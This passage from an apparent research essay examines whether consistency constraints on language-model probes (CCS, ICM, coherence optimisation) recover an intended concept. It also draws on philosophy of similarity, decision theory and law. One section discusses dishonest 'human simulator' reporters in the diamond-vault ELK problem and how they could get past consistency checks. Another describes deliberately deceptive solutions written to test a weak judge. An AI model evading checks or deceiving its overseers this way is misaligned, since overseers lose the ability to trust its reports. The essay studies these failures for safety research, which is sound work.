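Excluding the literal rule leaves the intended concept, but it also leaves versions of the rule that change just enough verdicts to remove the contradictions. In the table, changing any one of the majority's three verdicts is enough. The possible results are yes-yes-yes, yes-no-no and no-yes-no. These are the opinions of the three markers, and consistency doesn't determine which marker is right.

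To compare the candidates, suppose a system trains on *n* labels with an added penalty for contradictions. A share *q* of the labels are wrong, and the labeller's rule produces *c* contradictions. Let *d* be the smallest number of labels that must change to make the whole set consistent.

| Candidate | Labels it gets "wrong" | Contradictions |
|---|---|---|
| Literal labeller's rule | 0 | *c* |
| Tidied labeller's rule | *d* | 0 |
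| Intended concept | *qn* | 0 |

A large enough penalty rules out the literal rule, but it adds nothing to the loss of the tidied rule or the intended concept, so the choice between those two depends only on how well they fit the labels. The intended concept is itself one way of making the labels consistent, so *d* is never larger than *qn*, and the tidied rule always fits the labels at least as well as the intended concept does.

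The tidied rule fits the labels better than the intended concept does, by an amount that depends on the labelling errors. If the errors are random, each wrong label will tend to conflict with several correct ones, and the repair that changes the fewest labels is to correct it. Consistency then helps, because the tidied rule ends up close to the intended concept. If the errors follow a pattern, they may agree with each other. Suppose 250 of the supervisor's thousand labels are wrong but only 40 of them contradict anything else she says. Changing those 40 makes the set consistent, and the tidied rule disagrees with 40 of her original labels, while the intended concept disagrees with 250. The repair could even withdraw her correct remark about the third step and keep the essay's incorrect mark.

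### Can a human simulator stay consistent?

A tidied rule might still be difficult for a system to learn. The system can copy the supervisor's actual verdicts, but a tidied verdict on one essay has to fit with verdicts on many others. This difficulty came up when the Alignment Research Center offered prizes for ways to get the AI in the diamond vault to report what it has worked out.

One type of check compares a reporter's answers across many inputs. Suppose that plans containing an obscure computer command nearly always end with footage of a safe diamond, while similar plans without it often end in theft. A human simulator reports that the diamond is safe whenever the footage shows it is. Taken together, its answers imply that the command somehow prevents theft, which a person would find suspicious. A direct translator could report that the command tampers with the camera, which would explain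 the pattern.

In their original report, Christiano and colleagues suggested that a dishonest reporter could get around this by using an intermediate model, slightly better than the human's, to find and fix suspicious patterns. If the human's model has size *N*, the intermediate one might have size 2*N* and the predictor 10¹²*N*. The reporter could then run the intermediate model a million times with a tiny fraction of the computation needed to run the predictor once.

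A reader objected that this works only for tricks the intermediate model understands, and that the dishonest reporter will fail checks involving other tricks while the direct translator will pass them. One reply was that the dishonest reporter might do only slightly worse on the checks and make up for it by being simpler and faster. Giving consistency absolute priority might not help either, because people are wrong about some patterns, so an honest reporter could look less consistent to them than a dishonest one.

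The reader asked why the difference would be so slight. The counterexample's defender answered that the patterns people find most suspicious probably come from the largest gaps between the human's model and the predictor, and that even a modest improvement on the human's model would close many of those gaps. But the defender conceded that staying consistent over many inputs should be quite hard for a human simulator, since it has no information about which inputs its answers will be compared on. The defender wanted to see a workable check on which the direct translator could be expected to do best.

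This difficulty is greater for a reporter that imitates a person's verdicts one at a time than for one that works from a single coherent picture of the world, as the sailor does. His answers about whales agree with each other because they all follow from the same mistake, and he doesn't need to know which of them someone will compare. His answers could still conflict with the facts, for example if reports kept arriving of whales coming up for air, but that check uses evidence about whales as well as logic.

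The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes related proposals from some contestants, who wanted to reward a reporter for giving another AI useful information and use consistency checks to stop it from inventing answers. The Center's counterexample is a reporter that hides information in details the checks leave open, such as what is happening on the dark side of the moon. One can avoid such clearly irrelevant questions, but whenever tampering is plausible, the checks may also leave open whether it took place.

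Another proposal was to alter the predictor's internal state so that the reporter changes one answer, and then check whether its other answers change sensibly. The reporter could pass this test by detecting the alteration and simulating how a coherent person would answer if the altered claim were true. Training several reporters and requiring them to agree doesn't help unless some are already honest. If training favours human simulators, the reporters will mostly agree with each other.

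These worst-case arguments typically assume that simulating a human is much simpler or faster than translating the predictor's state. The Center also makes the pessimistic assumption that some of the tricks are tractable. The arguments show that the proposals are not guaranteed to work, but they don't show that a real system would behave this way.

### How many viewpoints are there?

Burns accepts that a future model may represent what humans would say as well as what it has worked out for itself. He thinks the approach could still work, because he expects the model to represent only a few truth-like features consistently. When a model reads an ordinary question, it may be useful to represent whether the answer is true and whether a human would think so. It is much less useful to represent whether Bill Gates would think so, unless the prompt asks. Burns usually imagines two to eight candidates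 remaining (one to three bits of uncertainty), and he thinks even 1,024 (ten bits) would be manageable.

Farquhar and colleagues disagree. They expect language models to have features for superstitions and for the beliefs of different political groups, cultures and famous people, because all of these help to predict text on the internet.

The two sides may partly be counting different things, since a model could represent thousands of viewpoints but use only a few on any one question. This is consistent with the lookup that Prakash and colleagues found, in which the model retrieves a character's belief when the question asks for it. Using only a few viewpoints per question favours Burns if the prompts are neutral. But the Alice experiments show how easily a prompt can make another viewpoint prominent, and real documents contain many people's opinions.

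Even a short list might be hard to compile. Burns suggests finding one truth-like feature, then searching for another that also satisfies the constraints but is uncorrelated with the first. But sensible people agree about most things. If two viewpoints agree on 95% of a balanced set of statements, their answers have a correlation of 0.9, so a search that requires zero correlation will miss the second one. Using only contested statements would help, but someone would have to find them first.

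Burns also proposes a way to tell the candidates apart without labels. On questions that no human can answer, the feature for what humans would say should be close to 50/50, while the feature for a superhuman model's own belief might be confident. When one reader worried that people are often confident and wrong, Burns replied that we can choose questions on which people have no real opinion. This seems a reasonable way to exclude the feature for what a typical human would say, but it wouldn't exclude one for a simulated character who is certain about everything.

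The test also requires a probe that can register uncertainty. CCS isn't designed to produce one, because its confidence term rewards extreme outputs. Levinstein and Herrmann point out that a confident output from the probe is therefore weak evidence that the model itself is confident.

Christiano was less worried about the number of rivals than his work on the vault might suggest. In a discussion of Burns's proposal, he said that other truth-like features wouldn't be a big problem if a model represents truth very simply, such as along a single direction, because answers calculated to look true would be far more complicated. He thought this would more likely than not hold for some time past human-level ability. He saw how simply a model represents the truth as the main question, and thought it mattered much less whether a method uses labels.

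## Salience: what decides between equally consistent features

A marker who judges essays by soundness and one who judges by polish can both pass the supervisor's checks. If a method trained on those checks learns one of these features rather than the other, something besides the checks determined which. Researchers usually call this factor salience, meaning how readily a learning method picks up a feature from a model's representations compared with other features.

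### How one feature can win when both pass

Suppose that, after normalisation, the activations for each text are just two numbers. One is +1 for true texts and −1 for false ones. The other is +3 or −3, and it tracks a rival feature that also flips between the two halves of each contrast pair. A CCS probe that puts a weight of 1 on either number gets these results:

| Feature the probe uses | Higher output | Lower output | Consistency loss | Confidence loss |
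|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth (±1) | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0 | 0.072 |
| Rival (±3) | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.002 |

Both features satisfy the consistency requirement exactly, but the rival's confidence loss is about thirty times smaller. A probe for truth could match that loss by tripling its weight, so the best achievable loss is the same for both. But training adjusts the weights gradually, and even a small weight on the rival lowers the loss a lot. Some versions of CCS rescale each number to the same spread, which would remove the difference here. In a real model, though, a feature that affects many of the thousands of numbers would still have an advantage over one that affects few.

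This suggests measuring a feature's salience by how much of the variation in the activations is associated with it. Principal component analysis (PCA), which Burns and colleagues used for their simpler alternative to CCS, does roughly this by finding the directions along which the data vary most.

Researchers often infer salience from the outcome. When a method finds a feature, they call the feature salient, then cite its salience to explain why the method found it. That explanation is circular unless they measure salience some other way or use it to predict something new, such as what a different method will find.

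### Banana and shed

Farquhar and colleagues tested a feature unrelated to the task. They reused the film reviews and the Chinchilla model from the Alice experiments and added a random word to the end of each prompt, "Banana" for half of the reviews and "Shed" for the other half. Both texts in a contrast pair got the same word.

With ordinary prompts, CCS, PCA and k-means (a method that sorts data into clusters) all classified the reviews well. With the random words, their accuracy fell to chance, 50%. PCA and k-means separated the "Banana" reviews from the "Shed" reviews instead. Many, but not all, of the 50 CCS runs did the same, some perfectly. The runs differed only in their random starting weights, so the loss and the data together didn't determine what CCS found.

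A plot of the main directions of variation shows the texts grouped mostly by the random word and, less clearly, by the review's sentiment. This is reasonably independent evidence for CCS that the word was more salient, but it explains little about PCA's result, because PCA picks the direction of greatest variation by definition.

Nobody would add "Banana" to a real dataset. Putting the word at the end also probably made it unusually prominent, since CCS normally reads the activations at the last token. Farquhar and colleagues reply that real data may contain patterns nobody has noticed, such as whether each question begins with "What" or "Why".

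### The wording of the prompt

In another experiment, Farquhar and colleagues changed only the prompt, without adding a distracting feature. They tested three prompts on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The default prompt was a question and an answer followed by "True or false?" A longer prompt, taken from the benchmark's creators, described a Professor Smith who was told to interpret questions literally, avoid common myths, and decline to comment unless completely certain. The third prompt gave the same instructions without mentioning the professor.

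On Chinchilla, accuracy was poor with the default prompt and better with either of the other prompts, especially for PCA and k-means. The differences were less systematic on the other models. Farquhar and colleagues argue that an instruction to read literally wouldn't affect a method that had found the model's knowledge.

The question of what happens when you break a mirror has one answer in folklore and another in fact, and I think the instructions make clear which answer is wanted. But choosing a prompt is still a practical problem, because all three are reasonable and the researchers could tell which worked best only by comparing the results with correct answers.

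### How much the CCS loss contributes

If the consistency loss were what led CCS to its answers, a method without that loss should often answer differently. Farquhar and colleagues therefore measured how often CCS and PCA agree. Suppose CCS is right 90% of the time and PCA 80% of the time. If their errors were independent, they would agree on

0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74%

of the questions. In every case the researchers tried, CCS and PCA agreed more often than this kind of calculation predicts.

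Two methods that both track the truth imperfectly will tend to fail on the same hard questions, so independence is a weak baseline for judging their agreement. The agreement is decent evidence that the CCS loss makes little difference to which feature the probe finds, but it doesn't identify that feature.

Scott Emmons had already reached a similar conclusion from the original results, in which PCA nearly matched CCS. In *Contrast Pairs Drive the Empirical Performance of Contrast Consistent Search* (2023), he credits most of the accuracy to the contrast pairs. Linear discriminant analysis, another standard technique, also came close. He suspects that even the remaining gap may have nothing to do with consistency, because CCS learns the constant *b* that sets its threshold between "yes" and "no", whereas the other two methods used a fixed threshold of zero.

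Emmons also gives a reason not to treat PCA as a method without any consistency requirement. Let *X* be a "Yes" text's score along some direction and *Y* the score of the matching "No" text. Normalisation makes both average zero, so the quantity that PCA maximises is

Var(*X* − *Y*) = E[*X*²] + E[*Y*²] − 2E[*XY*]

where E means the average over questions. The squared terms are large when the scores are extreme, which resembles confidence. The last term is large when the two scores have opposite signs, which resembles consistency. Here is what a single pair contributes:

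| *X* | *Y* | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | 4 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

Emmons credits this decomposition to Nora Belrose. It makes the agreement between CCS and PCA less surprising, and it means we can't conclude that consistency has no effect. The bottom row shows that PCA ignores features that take the same value on both texts. The features in the top two rows are equally consistent, but the larger one counts four times as much. Consistency therefore limits the candidates to features that flip between the two texts, and the choice among those depends on their size.

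Changing the loss doesn't always change the result much. In *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search*, Fry and colleagues (2023) replaced the CCS loss with their own and, at one setting, got a probe whose weights were very similar to those of the CCS probe. There is tentative evidence that a different setting gave higher accuracy.

### A professor's opinion, punctuation and tense

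Canavan and colleagues looked for the same problem in more realistic data and with more methods. In one experiment, they gave the pretrained model Llama 3.1 8B a school maths problem with one correct and one incorrect solution and asked which was more correct. They added a feature to one solution, chosen at random, so the feature carried no information about which solution was correct.

| Added feature | What changed | Effect on accuracy for most methods |
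|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | The prompt says a professor gave the answer that this solution reaches | Fell by more than 10 percentage points |
| Punctuation | Extra exclamation marks, question marks and full stops | Stayed within 5 points |
| Tense | Past or future tense instead of present | Stayed within 2 points |

The researchers suggest that the professor's opinion is more salient to the model than punctuation, and punctuation more salient than tense. They rightly present this as a hypothesis, since they infer the ranking from the drops in accuracy. The sycophancy result also has another possible explanation. Professors are usually right about school maths, so the model may be relying on normally good evidence in a dataset deliberately built to make it uninformative.

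The small effects also show that an irrelevant feature doesn't take over just because it is present and satisfies the constraints. If we could predict which features will take over, we might be able to remove them or avoid the datasets that contain them.

### Asking for one feature and getting another

*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* includes a better test, in which the same data contain two features and the prompt specifies which one to use. The LIAR dataset consists of statements from a fact-checking website, each labeled for factual correctness and political leaning, which are uncorrelated. With a prompt to judge whether a statement was left-wing, every method's answers matched political leaning better than factual correctness.

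When the prompt asked whether the statement was factually correct, nearly every method still matched political leaning better than factual correctness. The only exceptions were ensembles that combined many PCA directions. Someone who had run only the political prompt would have concluded that the methods follow the prompt.

Fact-checking politicians is hard for a small model that must answer immediately, but a statement's wording often reveals its political leaning. The methods may have followed political leaning partly because the model had little usable information about the facts.

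The other dataset, Civil Comments, is less open to this objection. The researchers asked either whether an online comment was toxic or whether it was sexually explicit, and both are fairly visible in the text. When they asked about sexual explicitness, the answers from every method except bootstrapping still matched toxicity about as well as they matched explicitness, or better. The PCA ensembles that had avoided the problem on LIAR didn't avoid it here.

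The easy-to-hard probe failed too, following political leaning and toxicity even though it had learned from correct labels. A modified normalisation designed to remove distracting features didn't help noticeably when the researchers tried it on the professor's opinion.

Canavan and colleagues worry that such failures would go unnoticed in practice. They found these failures because they had the correct labels for both features, but people are most likely to use an unsupervised method when they have labels for neither.

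### Poems about the sun

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* reports a different kind of failure. The researchers imagined a person who likes poems about the sun. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write pairs of poems, made sure that exactly one poem in each pair contained the word "sun", and labelled that one as better. They then ran ICM with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, telling the model only to judge which poem is better, and ICM did no better than random guessing.

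The paper says the concept isn't salient to the model, though it is much easier to detect whether a poem mentions the sun than whether a political claim is accurate. The model had no reason to connect "better" with the sun. The researchers also note that the model's concept of a good poem is unrelated to the sun, and they designed the task to be impossible for this reason.

A feature can be salient because it is prominent in the activations, like the word "Banana", or because it is what the model would expect a particular request to mean. CCS depends mostly on prominence, whereas ICM also uses the meaning of the labels and the question. If the supervisor asks ICM for "good" essays, she'll probably get something like what people usually mean by a good essay, which might include soundness but might also include polish.

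### Coherence as a prior

A defender of consistency methods can accept all of these results. The constraints leave many sets of answers open, but a model trained on a vast amount of text doesn't assign them all the same probability. If it assigns the intended set a higher probability than the alternatives, searching for the most coherent set might still find the intended one. Coherence then acts as a prior, a weighting of the possible sets before anyone looks at the labels.

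I think this is the best defence of the approach, and Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, develop it mathematically. Take a complete set of answers *a*₁, …, *a*ₙ, one for each question. Its coherence is

log₂ *P*(*a*₁) + log₂ *P*(*a*₂ | *a*₁) + … + log₂ *P*(*a*ₙ | *a*₁, …, *a*ₙ₋₁)

where each term is the log of the probability the model gives to an answer after seeing the earlier ones. The sum is the log probability of the whole set. With the sign reversed, it is the number of bits needed to write the answers down in a code based on the model's predictions, so a coherent set of answers has a short description.

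In their example, 30% of people put mayonnaise on both burgers and fries, and nobody uses it on only one of them. Thirty-five percent put mustard on burgers and 35% put ketchup on fries, but only 17.5% do both. Mayonnaise isn't the most popular sauce for either food, but "mayonnaise for both" has a coherence of log₂ 0.3, or about −1.7, which is higher than the about −2.5 for mustard and ketchup.

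ICM's mutual predictability is similar but predicts each label from all the others instead of only the earlier ones. Qiu and colleagues also show that simple bootstrapping approximates coherence optimisation under some conditions. For their algorithm to be exact, the total would have to be the same regardless of question order. This isn't strictly true of language models, and how large the resulting error can be is an open question.

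### What the guarantee covers

Suppose someone has correct labels for *N* randomly chosen questions. Let *L* be the description length of a candidate set of answers, in bits, and δ the acceptable probability that the guarantee fails. The theory scores each candidate as

share of labels matched − √[(2*L* + log₂ e + log₂(1/δ)) / 2*N*]

and picks the one with the highest score. The second term is a penalty for long descriptions, and it shrinks as the number of labels grows. If the correct set of answers has length *L**, then with probability at least 1 − δ the winner's accuracy over all the questions is at least

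1 − √[(4*L** + 2 log₂ e + 2 log₂(1/δ)) / *N*]

With 10,000 labels, δ = 0.05 and a correct set that takes 100 bits to describe, the guarantee is about 80%. If the correct set takes 1,000 bits, the guarantee drops to about 37%. With 100 labels and a correct set that takes 100 bits, the bound is below zero, so it guarantees nothing.

Qiu and colleagues' main theorem concerns the choice of prior. A lower bound of this general kind is highest when the prior is as close as possible to the distribution that generated the correct answers, and they argue that a pretrained model is the closest available prior. They note that the result applies to worst-case outcomes, that the method with the best lower bound may not be the best in practice, and that they haven't compared coherence with other ways of penalising complexity.

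The main limitation of the argument from consistency is that the guarantee needs labels. Qiu and colleagues describe the overall approach as semi-supervised, with the supervision coming from the model's earlier training. They suggest that maximising coherence alone, using a model that has already learned from labelled data, can be equivalent to maximising the full score. But this is a conjecture supported by a heuristic argument, and it holds only for a suitable number of unlabelled questions.

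The guarantee also requires the labels to be correct. We can apply the score to the essays, using 400 labels, δ = 0.05 and made-up description lengths. The eight types of essay are equally common.

| Rule | Bits | Score with the supervisor's labels | Score with correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "good" | 1 | 0.65 | 0.40 |
| Polished | 6 | 0.60 | 0.35 |
| Sound | 10 | 0.57 | 0.82 |
| Sound or polished | 17 | 0.78 | 0.53 |

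With correct labels, soundness is selected even though polish has a higher prior. With the supervisor's own labels, the labeller's rule is selected. Soundness, polish and the degenerate rule that approves everything each match only three-quarters of her labels, so the choice among those three depends on the prior. With many labels, making soundness the easiest feature to describe wouldn't be enough to get it selected. The penalty for a longer description shrinks as *N* grows, but soundness still mismatches a quarter of the labels.

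A pretrained model learns to predict what people write, which is a good guide to the right answer in school arithmetic. But when the question is whether a polished argument is sound, people's writing may contain the same mistake as the supervisor's labels. A model that predicts that writing well would then assign fairly high probability to the mistaken verdicts.

### Evidence for the prior, and coherent falsehoods

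In one of their preliminary experiments, Qiu and colleagues had a Llama model with a billion parameters repeatedly revise its answers to 100 maths problems, using its other answers as examples. Average accuracy rose from about 25% to 36% in the best configuration, and from roughly 30% to 40% on separate problems. So coherence helped, although accuracy typically peaked about halfway through a run and then fell. Earlier attempts had sometimes collapsed until the researchers took half of the samples from the model's original context.

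In another experiment, GPT-5 wrote honest and deliberately deceptive solutions to groups of related maths problems, and a much weaker model judged them. The judge assigned higher probabilities to the deceptive solutions when it scored them one at a time, but the honest ones did better on a measure of how much the solutions in a group helped to predict each other. This suggests that coherence can reveal errors that a weak judge misses in single cases.

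Qiu and colleagues go further and claim that making answers plausible across many related contexts is equivalent to being truthful. This seems too strong, because the sailor's answers about whales support each other very well. The experiment used deception written on request, and the researchers acknowledge that deception might look different when it arises naturally or through adversarial training.

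They also consider the objection that their method could settle on a coherent conspiracy theory. They reply that pretraining data includes a great deal of factual text, so most such theories would start with low coherence, and that better reasoning exposes contradictions that are hard to spot. They leave open whether this is enough to single out one best set of answers. The reply works well against a theory that conflicts with most of what people write, but less well against a common mistake, which is what biased labels usually contain.

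### Grue, and what a supervisor could have meant

The philosopher Nelson Goodman raised a more general version of this problem in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). He defined a thing as "grue" if it is green and examined before some future date, or blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so our evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. But the two claims disagree about emeralds that nobody examines before that date.

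What counts as simple depends on the language you start with. Goodman made this point in reply to the objection that "grue" should be rejected because its definition is complicated and mentions a date. He defined "bleen" in the same way with the colours reversed. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" as basic words would have to define "green" as "grue if examined before the date, and bleen otherwise". Description length likewise depends on the model whose predictions supply the code.

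Goodman thought we should prefer "green" because people have long used it, and words like it, to make successful predictions. He called such words entrenched. This gives some support to the defence from priors, because a model trained on human text has presumably picked up our entrenched concepts. A good prior can therefore make "sound until 2030 and polished afterwards" a very unlikely standard for marking essays, even though no consistency check excludes it. The same goes for most of the arbitrary features in Farquhar and colleagues' theorems.

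Entrenchment gives us little reason to favour the intended concept over the rivals that cause trouble in the experiments, because those rivals are mostly ordinary concepts that people use all the time. Polish, "what most people think" and "what the professor said" are all just as entrenched as soundness.

David Lewis, another philosopher, held that some properties are more natural than others, meaning that things that share them really do resemble each other. On his view, what a word means depends partly on how people use it and partly on how natural the candidate meanings are. This would explain how the supervisor can mean "sound" when "sound or polished" fits her verdicts perfectly. Soundness fits them less well but is more natural than the combination. If naturalness counts for enough, she means soundness and has marked a quarter of the essays wrongly.

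Qiu and colleagues' score has a similar structure, rewarding fit to the labels and penalizing complexity. But Lewis was talking about which properties are natural in the world, while the score depends on which are easy for a particular model to describe, and the two can rank properties differently. Soundness is arguably more natural than polish, since standards of good prose vary with time and taste. But polish might still be easier for a language model to describe, because it shows in every sentence, whereas soundness depends on how the sentences fit together.

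We could therefore expect a prior to favour the concept the supervisor meant when the model can describe it more easily than every rival that fits her labels and passes her checks about equally well. Mathematical correctness on school problems seems to meet this condition, at least when no professor has offered an opinion. The preference for poems about the sun clearly doesn't. It's hard to say in advance whether soundness does. If researchers had both sets of verdicts on the same essays, they could compute the model's coherence for each and see which is higher. This would also measure salience without waiting to see what a method finds, but they would need the correct verdicts.

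## Equivalence: deciding which problems must get the same answer

If a model picks up polish more readily than soundness, the supervisor could try to rule polish out directly. She could require two essays with the same argument to get the same mark, however well or badly they are written. This extends the padding check, and like that check it depends on an equivalence relation, a sorting of problems into groups whose members must get the same answer. Somebody has to choose the sorting, and there is a simple argument that choosing it well already takes knowledge of the intended concept:

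1. A requirement to give the same answer applies only to problems that someone has declared equivalent.
2. Any two distinct problems are alike in some respects and different in others.
3. Which of these respects matter depends on the intended concept.
4. So choosing the equivalences correctly takes knowledge of the intended concept.

If this circularity argument is right, the only information the constraint can carry about what the supervisor means is information she has already put into it. The argument leaves open how much she needs to know, and whether it is the kind of knowledge she lacks.

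### Two supervisors and eight types

A marking rule gives "good" or "not good" to each of the eight types of essay, so there are 2⁸ = 256 rules. If an equivalence relation divides the types into *k* groups, and all types in a group must get the same mark, 2ᵏ rules remain.

Suppose a second supervisor, an editor, marks the same essays. By "good" she means "publishable", which for her takes both a sound argument and polished prose. Here is what happens to her concept, the first supervisor's concept ("sound") and the first supervisor's labelling rule ("sound or polished") as the sorting ignores more differences:

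| Differences ignored | Groups | Rules left | "Sound" | "Sound or polished" | "Sound and polished" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 256 | passes | passes | passes |
| Length | 4 | 16 | passes | passes | passes |
| Length and prose | 2 | 4 | passes | fails | fails |

The four rules in the last row are "sound", "unsound" and the two constant rules, each of which gives every essay the same mark. This is an excellent result for the first supervisor, because the rule that reproduces her mistakes is gone.

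The same sorting is bad for the editor because it rules out the concept she had in mind. The nearest surviving rule, "sound", wrongly approves the two types of essay that are sound but rough. Examining the essays more closely wouldn't reveal which sorting to use. If both supervisors had seen only polished sound essays and rough unsound ones, even their labels would have been identical.

### Why only one sorting is enough

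The last row of the table is an example of a more general result. If the intended concept marks some types good and others not good, and the sorting doesn't rule it out, then no group can contain both kinds, so there are at least two groups.

If there are exactly two groups, one must contain all the good types and the other all the rest. If there are three or more, at least 2³ = 8 rules remain, and at least four of them are not the concept, its negation or either of the two constants. So the only sorting that leaves just those four rules is the concept's own division of the types into good and not good.

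Eight types can be divided into two groups in 127 ways. Each division allows two marking rules, one the reverse of the other, so there are 254 rules that aren't constant. A supervisor who names the right division only has to add which side is good. She has already supplied about seven of the eight bits needed to write out a marking rule.

Each time she declares two types equivalent, the number of remaining rules halves, unless her earlier declarations had already put the two in the same group. The padding check consists of four such pairs, which reduce the rules from 256 to 16, and ignoring prose adds two more, which reduce them to 4. If she then says that one sound type and one unsound type must get different marks, that rules out the two constant rules. One label then decides between the remaining two. In total she has given eight pieces of information, as many as if she had labelled the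 eight types one by one.

A single mistaken pair can rule out the intended concept. Suppose she gets the six pairs right but also declares a polished unsound type equivalent to a polished sound one. The two groups merge, and only the constants remain, which give every essay the same answer.

In this small example, then, equivalences are as costly in information as labels. Their value has to come from being easier to judge correctly.

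### Any two essays are alike in something

A possible objection to Premise 2 is that some problems are simply more similar than others, so we could require the same answer for the most similar ones without asking what anybody intends.

Nelson Goodman, the philosopher who invented "grue", argued against this in "Seven Strictures on Similarity" (1970). Suppose we measure similarity by counting shared properties, and treat a property as the class of things that have it. In a universe of *n* things, a class that contains a given pair can include or leave out each of the other *n* − 2 things, so every pair shares exactly 2ⁿ⁻² properties.

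For the eight types, this number is 2⁶ = 64. A long, polished, sound essay shares 64 properties with a short, polished, sound one. It also shares 64 with a short, rough, unsound essay, which differs from it in every respect listed in the original table.

Satosi Watanabe derived much the same result in 1969. It became known as the ugly duckling theorem, because by this measure a duckling and a swan are as similar as two swans.

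Excluding absurd properties from the count, such as being either this essay or that one, requires deciding which properties are real. Quine (1969) made this point about the whole approach, arguing that counting shared properties only replaces the question of similarity with the question of what counts as a property. Restricting the count to David Lewis's natural properties would remove the absurd ones, but it still wouldn't help the supervisor much, since length, polish and soundness are all ordinary properties.

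Goodman argues that giving more weight to important properties would not settle which things are alike, because importance varies with context and interest. At an airport, the pilot cares about how much a suitcase weighs and the owner cares about where it is going, so they would group the same luggage differently. He also imagines three glasses. The first contains water, the second hydrochloric acid, which is also colourless, and the third water dyed red with vegetable colouring. The first two look alike, but a thirsty person should group the first with the third.

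Goodman makes a similar point about science. We need at least part of a theory to say what counts as repeating an experiment, so we can't repeat the experiment first and then look for the theory it supports. Likewise, we need at least part of a theory to say what counts as asking a system "the same question again."

Premise 2 needs much less than the theorem. It is enough that an essay and its padded version differ in length but make the same argument, which nobody disputes. The theorem adds that a neutral measure of overall similarity can't determine which differences to ignore, so premise 3 has to specify them.

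### Maurice's holidays

The same problem arises in several other fields. In decision theory, it concerns transitivity, the requirement that made the supervisor's essay comparisons form a ranking.

In *Can a Humean be moderate?* (1993), the philosopher John Broome considers the moderate Humean view that no single preference is irrational but some combinations are, such as those that violate transitivity. This resembles the hope that consistency constraints will let us criticise a set of answers without taking a position on any one of them.

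Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, reconstructs Broome's objection. Maurice prefers staying at home to going to Rome, and going to Rome to going mountaineering. But he chooses mountaineering over staying at home, so his preferences are circular.

Maurice has a defence. Staying at home when he could have gone mountaineering would make him look like a coward, whereas staying at home when he could have gone to Rome would not. He says these are two different outcomes, and once we separate them his preferences form a proper ranking:

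home (instead of Rome) > Rome > mountaineering > home (instead of mountaineering)

He can make this move every time. Three options form three pairs, so there are 2³ = 8 possible patterns of choice, and only the six that correspond to a ranking satisfy transitivity. But if an option counts as a new outcome whenever the alternative changes, there are six outcomes and each appears in only one choice. No two preferences then share an outcome, so all eight patterns satisfy transitivity.

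The same would happen to the supervisor's rankings. Of the 1,024 possible sets of pairwise verdicts on five essays, only 120 are transitive. But if an essay counts as a different item in each comparison, so that "essay A compared with B" and "essay A compared with C" are separate items, all 1,024 satisfy transitivity.

Banning such distinctions isn't a good solution, because some of them are reasonable. In an example from the economist Amartya Sen, a guest chooses a big apple over an orange, an orange over a small apple, and, out of politeness, the small apple over the big one. Most people would accept that leaving the host the smaller apple is different from leaving her an orange.

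Broome suggests two ways to stop transitivity from becoming empty. We could treat two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one of them. Or we could allow any distinction but require people to be indifferent between two outcomes unless the outcomes differ in that way. Both rely on a judgement about what it is rational to care about, which the moderate Humean wanted to avoid.

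Others have looked for a test that leaves the judgement to Maurice. Dreier proposed asking whether Maurice, if he could have it, would prefer "home instead of Rome" to mountaineering. Mamou objects with the case of Mauricette, who makes the same three choices, but because going to Rome when she could have stayed at home makes her homesick. Her choices seem just as sensible, but she might well prefer skiing to any kind of staying at home, and would then fail the test.

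Mamou thinks moderate Humeanism survives because decision theory starts from a description that already captures whatever is relevant to the person choosing, and isn't meant to establish whether that description is legitimate. This may save the Humean, but it requires granting that the axioms don't determine which problems must get the same answer, which is what matters for consistency checks.

### Like cases in law

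The corresponding principle in law is that like cases should receive like treatment. Peter Westen argued in a 1982 article that this principle is empty, and Burton's *Comment on "Empty Ideas"* sets out the argument step by step. If "alike" meant alike in every respect, the principle would apply to nobody, because no two people are. If it meant alike in some respect, courts would have to treat everyone the same, because any two people are alike in some way. "Alike" must therefore mean alike according to some moral or legal standard. But a court that has such a standard can apply it to each case directly, so comparing cases adds nothing.

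The last step doesn't carry over to the supervisor. She has a standard, soundness, but she misapplies it to individual essays. A system that must treat a polished essay and its rough version alike may avoid a mistake she would make, even though the requirement came from her own standard.

Burton replies to Westen that rules are just as empty as equality. Suppose someone protests by hanging the Governor in effigy. The American constitution protects "the freedom of speech", but to decide whether this covers the protest, a court has to ask whether it is more like a speech criticising the Governor or more like hanging a person. Burton concludes that Westen's argument proves too much, because it would make us give up rules as well as equality, and he keeps both.

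Marking essays involves a similar judgement, because someone has to decide which essays a written definition of "good essay" covers, or which new essays are like the labelled ones. So premise 3 describes a general problem with conveying a concept, and this problem also applies to consistency constraints.

Peters agrees with Westen that the traditional principle is a tautology, but distinguishes it from a second principle that isn't. Under the second, how one person has been treated is itself a reason to treat another the same way. For example, if a judge wrongly gives one of two identical offenders probation, that might be some reason to give it to the other too, and fairness may sometimes require it. A supervisor who wants correct marks doesn't have the same reason to repeat a mistake. But a system that has wrongly approved a short essay can pass the padding check by wrongly approving the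 long version too.

### Similar people and the distance between them

Cynthia Dwork and colleagues turned the principle into a formula in *Fairness Through Awareness* (2011). Their definition of individual fairness, which *Providing a Philosophical Critique and Guidance of Fairness Metrics* (2021) quotes, starts with a number *d*(*x*, *y*) between 0 and 1 for how different two people are with respect to a particular task. Let *M*(*x*) be the probabilities that a system assigns to the possible outcomes for person *x*. The system is fair if, for every pair of people,

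distance between *M*(*x*) and *M*(*y*) ≤ *d*(*x*, *y*)

For a yes-or-no decision, the distance on the left is the difference between the two probabilities of "yes". If two university applicants are 0.1 apart and the system admits one with probability 0.7, it must admit the other with a probability between 0.6 and 0.8. At *d* = 0 the two probabilities must be equal, and at *d* = 1 the constraint allows any two probabilities. An equivalence relation is the special case in which every distance is either 0 or 1.

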